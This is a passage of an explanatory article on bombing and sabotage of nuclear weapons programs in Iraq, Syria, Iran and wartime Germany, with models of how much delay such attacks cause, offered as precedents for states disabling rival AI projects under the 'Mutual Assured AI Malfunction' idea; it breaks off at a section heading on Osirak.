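# Strikes and sabotage against weapons programs as precedents for suppressing AI projects

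## The cases and why they are compared with AI

Since the 1940s, states have repeatedly bombed, sabotaged or invaded other countries to keep them from building nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in countries that did not yet have the bomb. States also considered or planned attacks that they did not carry out. The Kennedy administration considered striking China's program in the early 1960s, and in the 1980s Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant, which India called off at the last minute. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) look to this history because they expect states to treat a rival's AI project in the same way, or think states should be ready to.

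### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon releases energy by fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, and its core must be made of a material that can sustain a fission chain reaction. In practice, this material is uranium-235 or plutonium-239, neither of which is found in nature in a usable form.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not fission easily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. This is hard because the two isotopes (versions of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons) have very similar chemical and physical properties, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains. Most plants turn the uranium into gas and feed it through centrifuges, which spin fast enough to pull the slightly heavier uranium-238 away from the uranium-235. Each pass raises the share of uranium-235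 only slightly, so the gas goes through many centrifuges in turn. Uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons-grade uranium usually has 90 percent or more.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent, the level used in weapons, comes early. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and at 4 percent the ratio is 24 to one. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted atoms. At 20 percent, only four remain for each atom of uranium-235. This is why a country with a working enrichment plant has a short "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. It is often just months, according to the Council on Foreign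 Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* Building the weapon takes further work. Civilian fuel programs and military programs use the same machines and expertise, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart.

The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium. The operators then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. This is easier in principle than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated with well-established chemistry. It is still hazardous industrial work, because spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. A reactor designed for the purpose can make weapons-grade plutonium in weeks or months. Fuel in a power reactor stays there for years and yields a poorer mix of plutonium isotopes, though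 the Union of Concerned Scientists maintains that this mix would also work in a weapon.

Reactors and centrifuges are quite different targets for an attacker. A reactor is one large building, and a program that depends on a single reactor has a chokepoint, a facility it needs and cannot quickly replace. Centrifuges are small machines that a state can spread over several halls or put under a mountain.

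The major technical barrier to building an atomic bomb is getting weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) judged that most contemporary states could design an early-generation bomb, and noted that American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. Turning a design into a reliable military weapon still takes a technical team, special facilities and money. Attackers have mostly targeted the places that make the weapons-grade material.

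Inspectors concentrate on the same material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA describes the purpose of safeguards as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. Inspectors compare a plant's books with what the state has reported and then verify that the material is present, a routine that the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens to a bank audit. They also compare the building with the design the state submitted, and take environmental samples in which traces of plutonium or HEU can reveal undeclared work. Seals and cameras provide monitoring between visits.

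Inspectors cannot stop a program, and they depend on the state to let them in. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (June 2026) reported that the UN nuclear agency had been unable to inspect the Iranian facilities affected by the war a year earlier.

### The attacks

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Two days later, in a statement reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), Israel's government said that the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs and that their target would be Israel. Iraq had placed the reactor under safeguards, and the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 487* (1981), noted the IAEA's testimony that Iraq's safeguards had worked satisfactorily until then.

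Iraq's program came under attack again in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States bombed many of the country's nuclear facilities as part of a larger campaign but did not know about all of them. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq with the stated aim of removing its weapons of mass destruction and the government that was supposedly building them. The RAND Corporation's study *Striking First* (2006) records that the invaders found no large chemical or biological arsenal and no substantial nuclear weapons program.

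In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, and Bush declined. Israel kept the raid secret, so it gave no public justification at the time, but there is little doubt that it wanted to deny Syria the ability to make plutonium.

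Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Neither government has officially acknowledged it or stated its aim, but the obvious one was to slow enrichment without starting a war.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly in 2025. On June 13, Israel began airstrikes that hit nuclear facilities and, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law, also targeted senior military personnel and nuclear scientists. On June 21, the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Donald Trump said in an address that night that the objective was "the destruction of Iran's nuclear enrichment capacity" (Miller Center transcript). The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, in a much wider war. Trump said he had ordered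 the attack to thwart Iran's nuclear and missile programs, but he also called on Iranians to overthrow their rulers (Associated Press, *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’*, 2026). Overthrowing a government goes well beyond delaying a weapons program, which makes the 2026 war harder to judge as a precedent.

### Strike, sabotage and invasion

The method limits what an attacker can achieve. A strike openly destroys facilities, usually from the air, but only those the attacker has already found. Sabotage does damage covertly, through agents, doctored equipment or malicious code, so the attacker can deny responsibility. An invasion takes the territory, so the invader can search buildings and replace the government, but at enormous expense and loss of life. According to *Striking First*, major preventive attacks often cannot be expected to produce a decisive result unless the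 attacker conquers and remakes the target state.

Attackers also combine strikes and sabotage. During the Second World War, the Allies believed that a plant in German-occupied Norway was the main chokepoint of the German bomb program because it made heavy water, which one type of reactor uses. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942. In November 1943, Allied bombers set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

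The number of chokepoints in a program seems to matter more than the attacker's method. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, so Israel needed to destroy only that one to cause a delay. Before the 2025 strikes, Fuhrmann listed six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

Governments tend to call such attacks preemptive, but scholars mostly do not. A preemptive attack targets an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. The attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it, perhaps because the other side will acquire a new weapon, and would rather fight now. *Striking First* describes the Osirak raid and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as classic preventive attacks. The bombing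 of Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 fits neither category well, since a war was already under way for other reasons.

People have confused preemptive with preventive strikes since 2002, when the Bush administration's National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for both. Israel announced "preemptive strikes" on Iran in February 2026, according to DW's *Donald Trump's Iran objectives* (2026). Trump said the threat had been imminent but provided no evidence, according to Reuters' *Ordered Iran strikes to thwart Tehran's nuclear, missile programs* (2026).

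International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually rejects a preventive one. Some lawyers have proposed a looser test, under which a state may strike when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, even if no attack is near. This test would cover the Osirak strike, and Trump's phrase in 2026, "our last best chance to strike", follows the same reasoning. The proposal is not widely accepted.

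Lawyers divided along these lines over the 2025 strikes. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the strikes were much closer to preventive war than to self-defense, because Iran showed no open sign of preparing a nuclear attack and negotiations were still going on when the bombing began. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues instead that Israel was responding lawfully to an imminent attack. Gill's argument seems stronger on the nuclear question, since Iran had not built a bomb and so could hardly have been about to use one.

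The distinction also changes what intelligence an attacker needs. A preemptive attack requires knowing what the enemy is about to do, while a preventive attack requires predicting what the enemy will be able to do, and will want to do, years from now. Such predictions are much harder to make, and an attack on an AI project would nearly always depend on them.

### What an AI project consists of

AI projects need computing power, or compute, from specialized chips. Developers install these chips by the thousands in large data centers that use a lot of electricity and cooling. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Leading AI developers spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

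The most distinctive use of the chips is in a training run, a computation that can last for months. Software feeds the model enormous amounts of data and keeps adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. When the run ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and they are stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, even if they had no part in training it.

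AI projects also depend on methods, meaning code, ways of preparing data and accumulated knowledge of what works. Researchers publish some of this, companies keep some of it secret, and staff carry much of it in their heads and can change employers or countries.

Chips and data centers are somewhat like a reactor or a centrifuge hall in that an attacker can find and destroy them. Model weights and methods are information, so an AI project can copy them. A nuclear program also has information, in its bomb designs and its engineers' experience, but it cannot copy its highly enriched uranium.

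### Who draws the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most developed version. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state is first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals are in danger whether or not that state can control it, so the rivals will act beforehand to disable the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and want states to maintain it deliberately so that the threat of sabotage deters anyone from bidding for dominance. The argument relies heavily on weapons precedents. They liken covert interference with a training run to Stuxnet, recall that the United States seriously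 considered crippling China's nuclear program, and propose treating advanced AI chips the way states treat enriched uranium. They also hold that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, though critics dispute this.

### What the precedents have to settle

A threat to sabotage AI projects carries little weight if sabotage would delay them only briefly. The first question is therefore how often attacks on weapons programs delayed them, and by how much once the target had responded. The second is how often an attack drove the target into a covert program, hidden from inspectors and foreign intelligence, that it would otherwise have pursued less urgently or not at all. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that the Osirak raid did this in Iraq. If that is typical, the nuclear record is more a warning against sabotaging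 AI projects than a model for it. The third question is which of these effects would carry over to AI, where the target may still have the model weights after an attacker destroys its data center.

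## How to measure the delay an attack causes

Destroying a plant that takes five years to rebuild may delay a weapons program by less than five years. Suppose a program needs weapons-grade material and a working weapon design, and separate teams pursue them at the same time. The program finishes when the slower team does. The faster team can fall behind by some amount without changing that date, and schedulers call this amount slack, or float. *Best Practice 7*, scheduling advice from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines it as the time a task can slip before the program's estimated finish date moves.

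If an attack delays a part of the program by *d* years and that part has *s* years of slack, the whole program is delayed by *d* − *s* years, or not at all if *s* is larger. A chokepoint is a part for which *d* is much larger than *s*. The same subtraction would apply to an AI project that lost compute while it still had some to spare.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical weapons program, producing the bomb material will take 6 more years and designing the weapon will take 9. The two tasks run in parallel, so the first bomb is 9 years away and material production has 3 years of slack. A strike then destroys the material plant and adds 5 years to production. The material will now take 11 years, which delays the first bomb by 2 years.

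Suppose the target then responds by multiplying its effort by *k*, and this divides the remaining 11 years by *k*. The net delay is 11/*k* − 9 years, which reaches zero when *k* is about 1.22. With a quarter more effort, *k* is 1.25 and the remaining time falls to 8.8 years, so the bomb arrives about ten weeks earlier than it would have without the attack.

| Rise in effort after the strike | Years to the first bomb | Net delay in years |
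|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 22% | 9 | 0 |
| 25% | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 7.3 | −1.7 |

The result depends heavily on which part was slower before the strike. If material instead needs 9 years and design 6, the same strike pushes the program from 9 years to 14, because material had no slack. A quarter more effort brings that down to 11.2 years, a net delay of 2.2, and the target would have to increase its effort by more than half to cancel the delay completely. The two cases differ only in how far along design is relative to material, and the designers may be working in an ordinary office that satellite images would not reveal. To predict the delay, an attacker therefore needs good intelligence about the parts of the program it is not bombing.

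### How a target can reschedule

Real programs have far more than two parts, and many tasks cannot start until others finish. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a hypothetical program with about 200 tasks. The longest chain of dependent tasks, known as the critical path, sets the finishing date. An attacker with a limited budget disrupts the tasks that will delay that date the most. The target sees what the attacker has done and rearranges its work to finish as early as it can.

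A task with slack can be the best target, even though its slack reduces the delay an attack causes. Military planners who heard about this problem typically assumed that the best target must lie on the critical path. Brown and colleagues give a small counterexample in which attacking any task on the critical path delays the project by two weeks. Another task has two weeks of slack, but an attack would set it back six weeks and so delay the project by four.

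Their treatment of the response is also more realistic than a single *k*. Extra resources can shorten a task, but only down to a limit, which *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) calls the task's "crashed duration." If the target in the worked example cannot restore its supply of material in under 10 years however much it spends, one year of delay will remain. But to cancel the delay, the target only has to cut the time for material from 11 years to 9, without speeding up the design team.

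The target may also be able to change methods. The 2009 model includes three ways of enriching uranium, and the target picks one after seeing the attack. If a second route to material would take 10 years from the day of the strike, even completely destroying the first gains the attacker at most one year. The modelers favored the attacker by assuming it would learn the target's chosen method early enough to disrupt it. But they also limited the attacker by letting it act only once, when a real one could watch the response and attack again.

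In all these versions, *k* stands for speed, not spending or staff. The political scientist Dan Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000 after the Osirak raid. Yet Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid. A large rise in effort can produce a much smaller rise in speed, particularly when a program is badly run or is trying to master something new.

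### What the model leaves out

The model describes a state that is already building a bomb. If a state is only keeping the option open, its effort is zero, and multiplying zero by any *k* still gives zero. Yet an attack may lead such a state to decide to build a weapon. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) argues that the Osirak raid pushed Iraq into that decision and also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. The model can represent the slower route as extra years, but it can't represent the decision, which may matter more.

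The same question has come up over Iran. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), written as the war entered its seventh month, suggested that Iran's case for building a weapon might be getting stronger. In her 2011 brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer expected this danger to be greatest in advanced programs. A state that has spent heavily on nuclear technology has powerful people with a stake in restoring it. It also has the knowledge to rebuild quickly, so *d* is small to begin with. A state with only the beginnings of a program may decide that starting again is not worth it.

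A second omitted factor favors the attacker, because foreign suppliers may stop helping a program after an attack, as France did when it refused to help Iraq after 1981. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) calls this an indirect benefit of striking, since an attack can "stigmatize" a program among its suppliers. If a state cannot make the equipment itself, losing a supplier could extend a five-year rebuilding time indefinitely. In the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, says in discussing Syria that military action can halt a program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Neither point applies much to Iran, which by 2012 relied far less on outsiders than Iraq or Syria had.

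The model also leaves out the chance that a war or a change of regime ends the program before it succeeds. Ramberg observes that a longer interruption makes this more likely. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each year there is a 5 percent chance that such an event ends the program for good. A program that needs 9 years then has a 63 percent chance of finishing. If a strike stretches this to 11 years, the chance falls to 57 percent. If the target then works harder and needs only 8.8 years, the chance rises to 64 percent. A short delay does not improve the attacker's odds by much unless the program is in unusual danger during the delay.

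Iraq may have been such a case. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed, and had to let in inspectors, who dismantled what the bombing had missed. Ramberg thinks Iraq was then within a few years of a weapon. *The Begin Doctrine*, an analysis from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that later developments postponed both the Iraqi and the Syrian programs for much longer than the "technical delays" might have. That is probably right about the history, but it is less useful for planning, because no one in Israel in 1981 could have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait. An attacker can fairly claim credit for raising the odds that such an event would come in time, but not for the event itself.

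### A history that did not happen

The delay an attack causes is the date the program finished minus the date it would have finished without the attack. Historians can only estimate the second date, and reasonable estimates can differ so much that the attack appears to have delayed the program under one and sped it up under another.

The delay attributed to a strike depends on why the target raised its effort, and inspecting the damage can't settle that. In the worked example, suppose everyone agrees that the strike added 5 years to the time needed to produce material, the target raised its effort by a quarter, and the bomb arrived after 8.8 years. A critic of the strike says that the target worked harder because of the attack. Without it the bomb would have taken 9 years, so the strike sped the program up slightly. A defender says that the government was going to raise its effort anyway,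 perhaps because a neighbor was arming. In that case the bomb would have taken 9 / 1.25 = 7.2 years without the strike, which therefore delayed it by 1.6 years.

Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb by as much as 15 years, while Reiter finds no substantial delay. Part of the difference is over slack, meaning whether other unfinished work would have held up the bomb anyway. Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid, took the absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 as proof that it had worked. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had still not solved several weapon design problems by then, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even with a supply of material. If he is right about the design work, we would expect no bomb in 1991 with or without the raid, so its absence is not evidence for either side.

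Better evidence exists, but it tends to appear late and to be flawed. Estimating the delay requires knowing how fast each part of the program was moving before the attack and what its leaders intended, and the people who know this usually can't talk. Reiter drew on accounts by four former Iraqi nuclear scientists, and much of that material appeared about two decades after the raid. One of the four, Khidhir Hamza, had by then lost the confidence of David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with him and came to think he exaggerated his experiences.

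### Damage, delay and outcome

Much confusion about these attacks comes from mistaking damage for delay. Damage is the physical harm to buildings and machines, which analysts can often judge from satellite images within days. Delay is how far the attack pushes back the program's finishing date. The outcome is whether the state ends up with a weapon, which may take decades to settle.

The 2025 strikes on Iran show that an attack can do heavy damage but cause only a short delay. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and a White House spokeswoman later said the American operation had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Within days of the American bombing, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests…* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) reported an early assessment that put the delay at only a few months. US intelligence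 later settled on a somewhat longer delay, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Before the strikes, analysts thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months, and afterward they thought it would need about nine months to a year.

The attackers wrecked Iran's enrichment plants and gained roughly half a year. A likely reason is that the plants had already done most of the enrichment. Iran had some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and bombing the plants did not affect any of it that had already been moved elsewhere. Inspectors could not establish where the uranium was after the strikes.

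Even the figure of half a year needs care, because these estimates give the time Iran would need if it decided to build a weapon, not the date when it will have one. US agencies believe that Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003. In May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, the estimate was still nine months to a year, which makes sense only if analysts thought that Iran had not started. The strikes had lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon, but Iran might never decide to build one. The estimates don't measure whether the strikes made that decision more likely.

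An attack that causes a longer delay can still lead to a worse outcome. It may set a hesitant government back two years but persuade it to build the bomb. Another attack may gain very little time, yet the program may collapse for other reasons. "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" Braut-Hegghammer asks in the Belfer Center brief. She answers that the attacker has to use the time to address the fears that made the target want a weapon. Ramberg is more pessimistic and expects the attacker to have to strike again, perhaps many times, unless the target openly gives up its program or inspectors get in to dismantle it.

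## Destroying a program's only reactor in Syria

Israel bombed Syria's reactor once, in 2007, and apparently never needed to bomb the program again. The strike looks more like a clean success than any other attack on a nuclear program. Much of the evidence for judging the strike is new, because in 2026 Syria's new government showed inspectors what the old one had hidden.

### The reactor and how it came to light

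Syria probably began building the reactor in 2001, in a canyon near the Euphrates in its eastern desert. The fullest official account is *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript of American officials taking questions from reporters. They described a gas-cooled reactor moderated by graphite, which slows the neutrons enough for the chain reaction to run on natural uranium, so the fuel doesn't need to be enriched. The officials concluded that the reactor was meant to make plutonium, because no power lines led from the building and Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

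North Korea helped Syria build the reactor at al Kibar in exchange for cash. North Korea was the only country to have built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years, and the Syrian one closely resembled the reactor at Yongbyon that supplies North Korea's own plutonium. The IAEA later estimated that al Kibar could have produced 25 megawatts of heat or more. A reactor of this kind makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day. Running at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would have produced six or seven kilograms annually, about enough for one bomb.

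Syria hid the project well. American agencies had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear personnel and Syrian officials dating to about 1997, and in 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere near Deir ez-Zor. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large, plain building that was already complete on the outside. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to disguise its outline, and analysts could see none of the cooling or electrical equipment they would expect at a reactor.

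In the spring of 2007, analysts used several dozen photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building during construction, to confirm that it was a reactor. They matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to satellite images. The officials would not say how they had acquired the pictures. Press accounts credit the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, with copying photographs of the reactor from a Syrian official's computer, which would explain how Israel learned what the building was.

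### Why Bush declined and Israel went ahead

Olmert asked Bush to bomb the reactor. In a passage of his memoir that Fuhrmann quotes, Bush wrote that destroying it would be "no sweat" for the Air Force, but he expected "severe blowback" if the United States attacked a country without warning it or making a public case first.

A public case would have been hard to make. US agencies were certain that the building was a reactor. They told Bush they believed it was for weapons, but they had low confidence in this because they had found no work on a bomb design and no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. An official at the 2008 briefing agreed with a reporter that the project made no sense without such a plant.

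The administration had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get Syria to dismantle the reactor or disable it permanently. Israel saw a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence, and it had little time. By early August the pipes and pumps that would bring cooling water from the river looked finished, so satellite images might show no further sign before the reactor started. The officials thought Syria probably still had weeks or months of testing to do, but they could not be sure. Bombing a reactor after it starts is much more dangerous because it can scatter radioactive material. The two governments had exchanged intelligence, and they seem to have disagreed less about the facts than about how long they could safely wait. According to the administration, Israel did not ask for its approval or receive it.

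### Silence and demolition

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor early on September 6, 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. The Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress in autumn 2007 and otherwise kept quiet until April 2008. A senior official explained that publicity might have pressured Syria to retaliate and led to a wider war.

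Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, denied that he had lost a nuclear facility, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel's silence about the strike probably helped, since it let him act as though nothing worth fighting over had happened. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel. The blowback that Bush had feared never came, although an open American attack might have provoked it.

Syria began destroying the evidence. Workers covered the wreck with tarpaulins and opened holes in it, probably to remove heavy equipment, and on October 10 they blew up what was left. The explosion exposed the thick concrete structures inside, which matched the photographs. This made American analysts more confident in their conclusion. By the end of the month Syria had buried the remains. It later put up a new building on the site and connected the cooling pumps to a water treatment plant about five kilometers away.

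The demolition worked better against inspectors. Syria let the IAEA visit al Kibar in June 2008 and said that the building had been a military installation connected with missiles. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from the Israeli munitions. The agency thought this improbable, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency also regretted that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. Its board then found Syria in breach of its obligations, but Syria continued to keep inspectors out of three other locations possibly connected with the reactor.

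### What Syria kept

Inspectors made little progress until 2024, when they took samples at the three locations. The samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site that the agency had not known about. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspectors had to tear down walls and go through narrow passages to reach the material inside, as ABC News reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

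Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The reactor at Yongbyon takes about 50 tonnes, so Syria seems to have kept a full load of fuel after its reactor was destroyed. Inspectors also visited a store of graphite, the other main material for the reactor, Axios reported in *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

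These findings change the usual explanation of why the program failed. *Syria Nuclear Overview*, which the nuclear security nonprofit NTI wrote before the 2026 findings, describes Syria as lacking full expertise in the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium ore to spent fuel. At the 2008 briefing, reporters asked where the fuel would come from and got no answer. The IAEA has now established that Syria made the fuel itself in an undeclared plant. One of the three related locations was for "planned reprocessing activities," according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). So Syria had fuel, a reactor that was nearly ready and at least a plan for extracting the plutonium.

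There is still no public evidence that Syria finished a reprocessing plant or worked on a weapon. Grossi calls the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons, but adds that "intentions cannot be judged." The IAEA's board closed the case by consensus in September 2026, although it had not learned everything (Murphy, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026). Britain's representative, Farrey, asked for further updates on where the uranium came from (*Syria*, 2026). Grossi said he had no current mandate to look further into the North Korean connection (Zappei and Colborne, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

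### How much the strike did and how much the war did

Syria kept fuel and graphite, but no one has found evidence that it began a second reactor. The fuel was useless for a bomb without a reactor, and Israel had destroyed the only one Syria could have used for this. Building another would probably have required North Korean help again. North Korea did not cut ties immediately, and it sent a senior delegation to Syria soon after the raid. But the project had depended on secrecy, and after April 2008 everyone knew what to look for and whom to watch.

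Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, supposedly for hospitals. The mineral makes concrete better at blocking radiation. After the raid, the commission asked for deliveries to stop and left the rest of the order uncollected, which is one small sign that Syria stopped building.

The years between the raid and the outbreak of civil war in 2011 are the best test of what the strike achieved by itself, and nobody detected a new reactor in that time. This evidence is limited, because nobody found the 73 tonnes of uranium either. Still, a reactor needs a large building and a lot of cooling water, so it is much harder to hide than boxes of uranium behind a wall. In August 2026 inspectors visited two more locations and found no nuclear material or equipment, though they were still waiting for sample results, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN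 report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

Al Kibar took about six years to build. If Syria had started again immediately and worked at the same pace, its second reactor would have been ready around 2013, two years into the civil war. Without the war, the strike could therefore have delayed the program by roughly six years, and probably longer, because Syria would have had to find a new hiding place. The war and the fall of Assad ended the program permanently.

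Syria's civil war might well have stopped work on a bomb even without the raid, but it would not have removed the plutonium the reactor could have made by then. The reactor could have started in late 2007 or early 2008 and run for about three years before the fighting began. At six or seven kilograms a year, it could have produced around 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps three bombs. Syria would still have had to extract the plutonium and design a weapon, so a Syrian bomb by 2011 seems unlikely. But without the strike, the plutonium would have been in spent fuel in a province that the jihadist group Islamic State mostly overran in 2014.

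It is harder to compare the strike with the diplomacy that the Bush administration had considered. Under threat of attack, Syria might have dismantled the reactor in front of inspectors, who might then have found the uranium in 2008 instead of 2026. Syria might also have stalled until the reactor was running. Nobody tried the diplomacy, and later evidence does little to show which outcome was more likely.

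### Heavy water in Norway

Germany's wartime nuclear program also depended on a single plant, and the Allies needed several attempts to put it out of action. German physicists had chosen heavy water over graphite to slow the neutrons in their reactors, and the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway was their only source of it. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs got into the plant and blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans had it working again within months. According to Fuhrmann, the hundreds of bombs that Allied aircraft dropped that November gained only a few more months.

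A single raid on Al Kibar delayed Syria's program by years because the reactor was one enormous piece of construction, while each attack on the Norsk Hydro chemical works delayed Germany's by months because the operators could replace parts. The damage at Norsk Hydro set Germany back less than Germany's own reaction, which was to give up on the plant and put the heavy water on a single ferry that saboteurs then sank.

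Germany would probably not have built a bomb even with all the heavy water it wanted. In 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the physicists carried on with a modest research effort. Their last experimental reactor, in early 1945, came fairly close to a sustained chain reaction but did not reach it, partly because they were short of heavy water. The Allied attacks may therefore have prevented a working reactor. But Germany would then have needed years to produce plutonium, extract it and build a weapon, so losing the heavy water may not have delayed a bomb at all. The Allies did not know this at the time, and they had good reason not to take the chance.

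### When removing a chokepoint works

Destroying a chokepoint works best when the program has only one and the attacker knows where it is. Both were true in Iraq and Syria, and Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that Iran had probably learned from them to spread out its facilities. The facility also has to take years to replace, which depends on the target country's ability to rebuild as much as on the facility itself. Syria could make fuel, but it had bought its reactor from the only country that still built that type.

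The attacker also has to act before the chokepoint has produced what the program needs. If al Kibar had run for a few years, Syria could have moved the spent fuel elsewhere, and bombing the reactor would not have destroyed the plutonium in that fuel. In Norway, the Allies had to attack the heavy water itself once the plant had made it. But a very early attack, while other parts of the program are far behind, may gain nothing, because the program can rebuild the facility before those parts need its output.

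Acting in time is difficult because the evidence tends to arrive late. After the photographs, Israel had a few months before the reactor might have started. American analysts could not identify the building's purpose a year before the strike, and if Israel had waited another year, it might have been bombing a running reactor.

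## The Osirak strike and the secret program that followed

The Osirak reactor in Iraq, which Israel bombed in 1981, was open to inspectors and poorly suited to making plutonium, unlike Syria's reactor, which was hidden and well suited to it. After the raid, Iraq began working on enrichment in secret, and by 1990 it was probably a few years from a bomb. The main dispute is over what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived.

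### The reactor France agreed to sell

Iraq had run a small Soviet research reactor since 1968. Around the end of 1974 it opened talks with France and asked for a gas-graphite reactor, the type Syria later built. Reiter notes that such a reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused to sell one and offered an Osiris-type research reactor instead, which sits in a pool of ordinary water and is used to test how materials withstand radiation. Iraq signed the contract in 1976, and the French called the reactor Osirak, from Osiris and Iraq. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, had already publicly described the purchase as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon."

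Iraq could have used Osirak to get bomb material in two ways. It could have taken the reactor's fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 percent, though one load was only about 12 kilograms. It could also have put natural uranium in or around the core to make plutonium, then extracted the plutonium in laboratories supplied by Italy.

### Sabotage in France and Iran's failed raid

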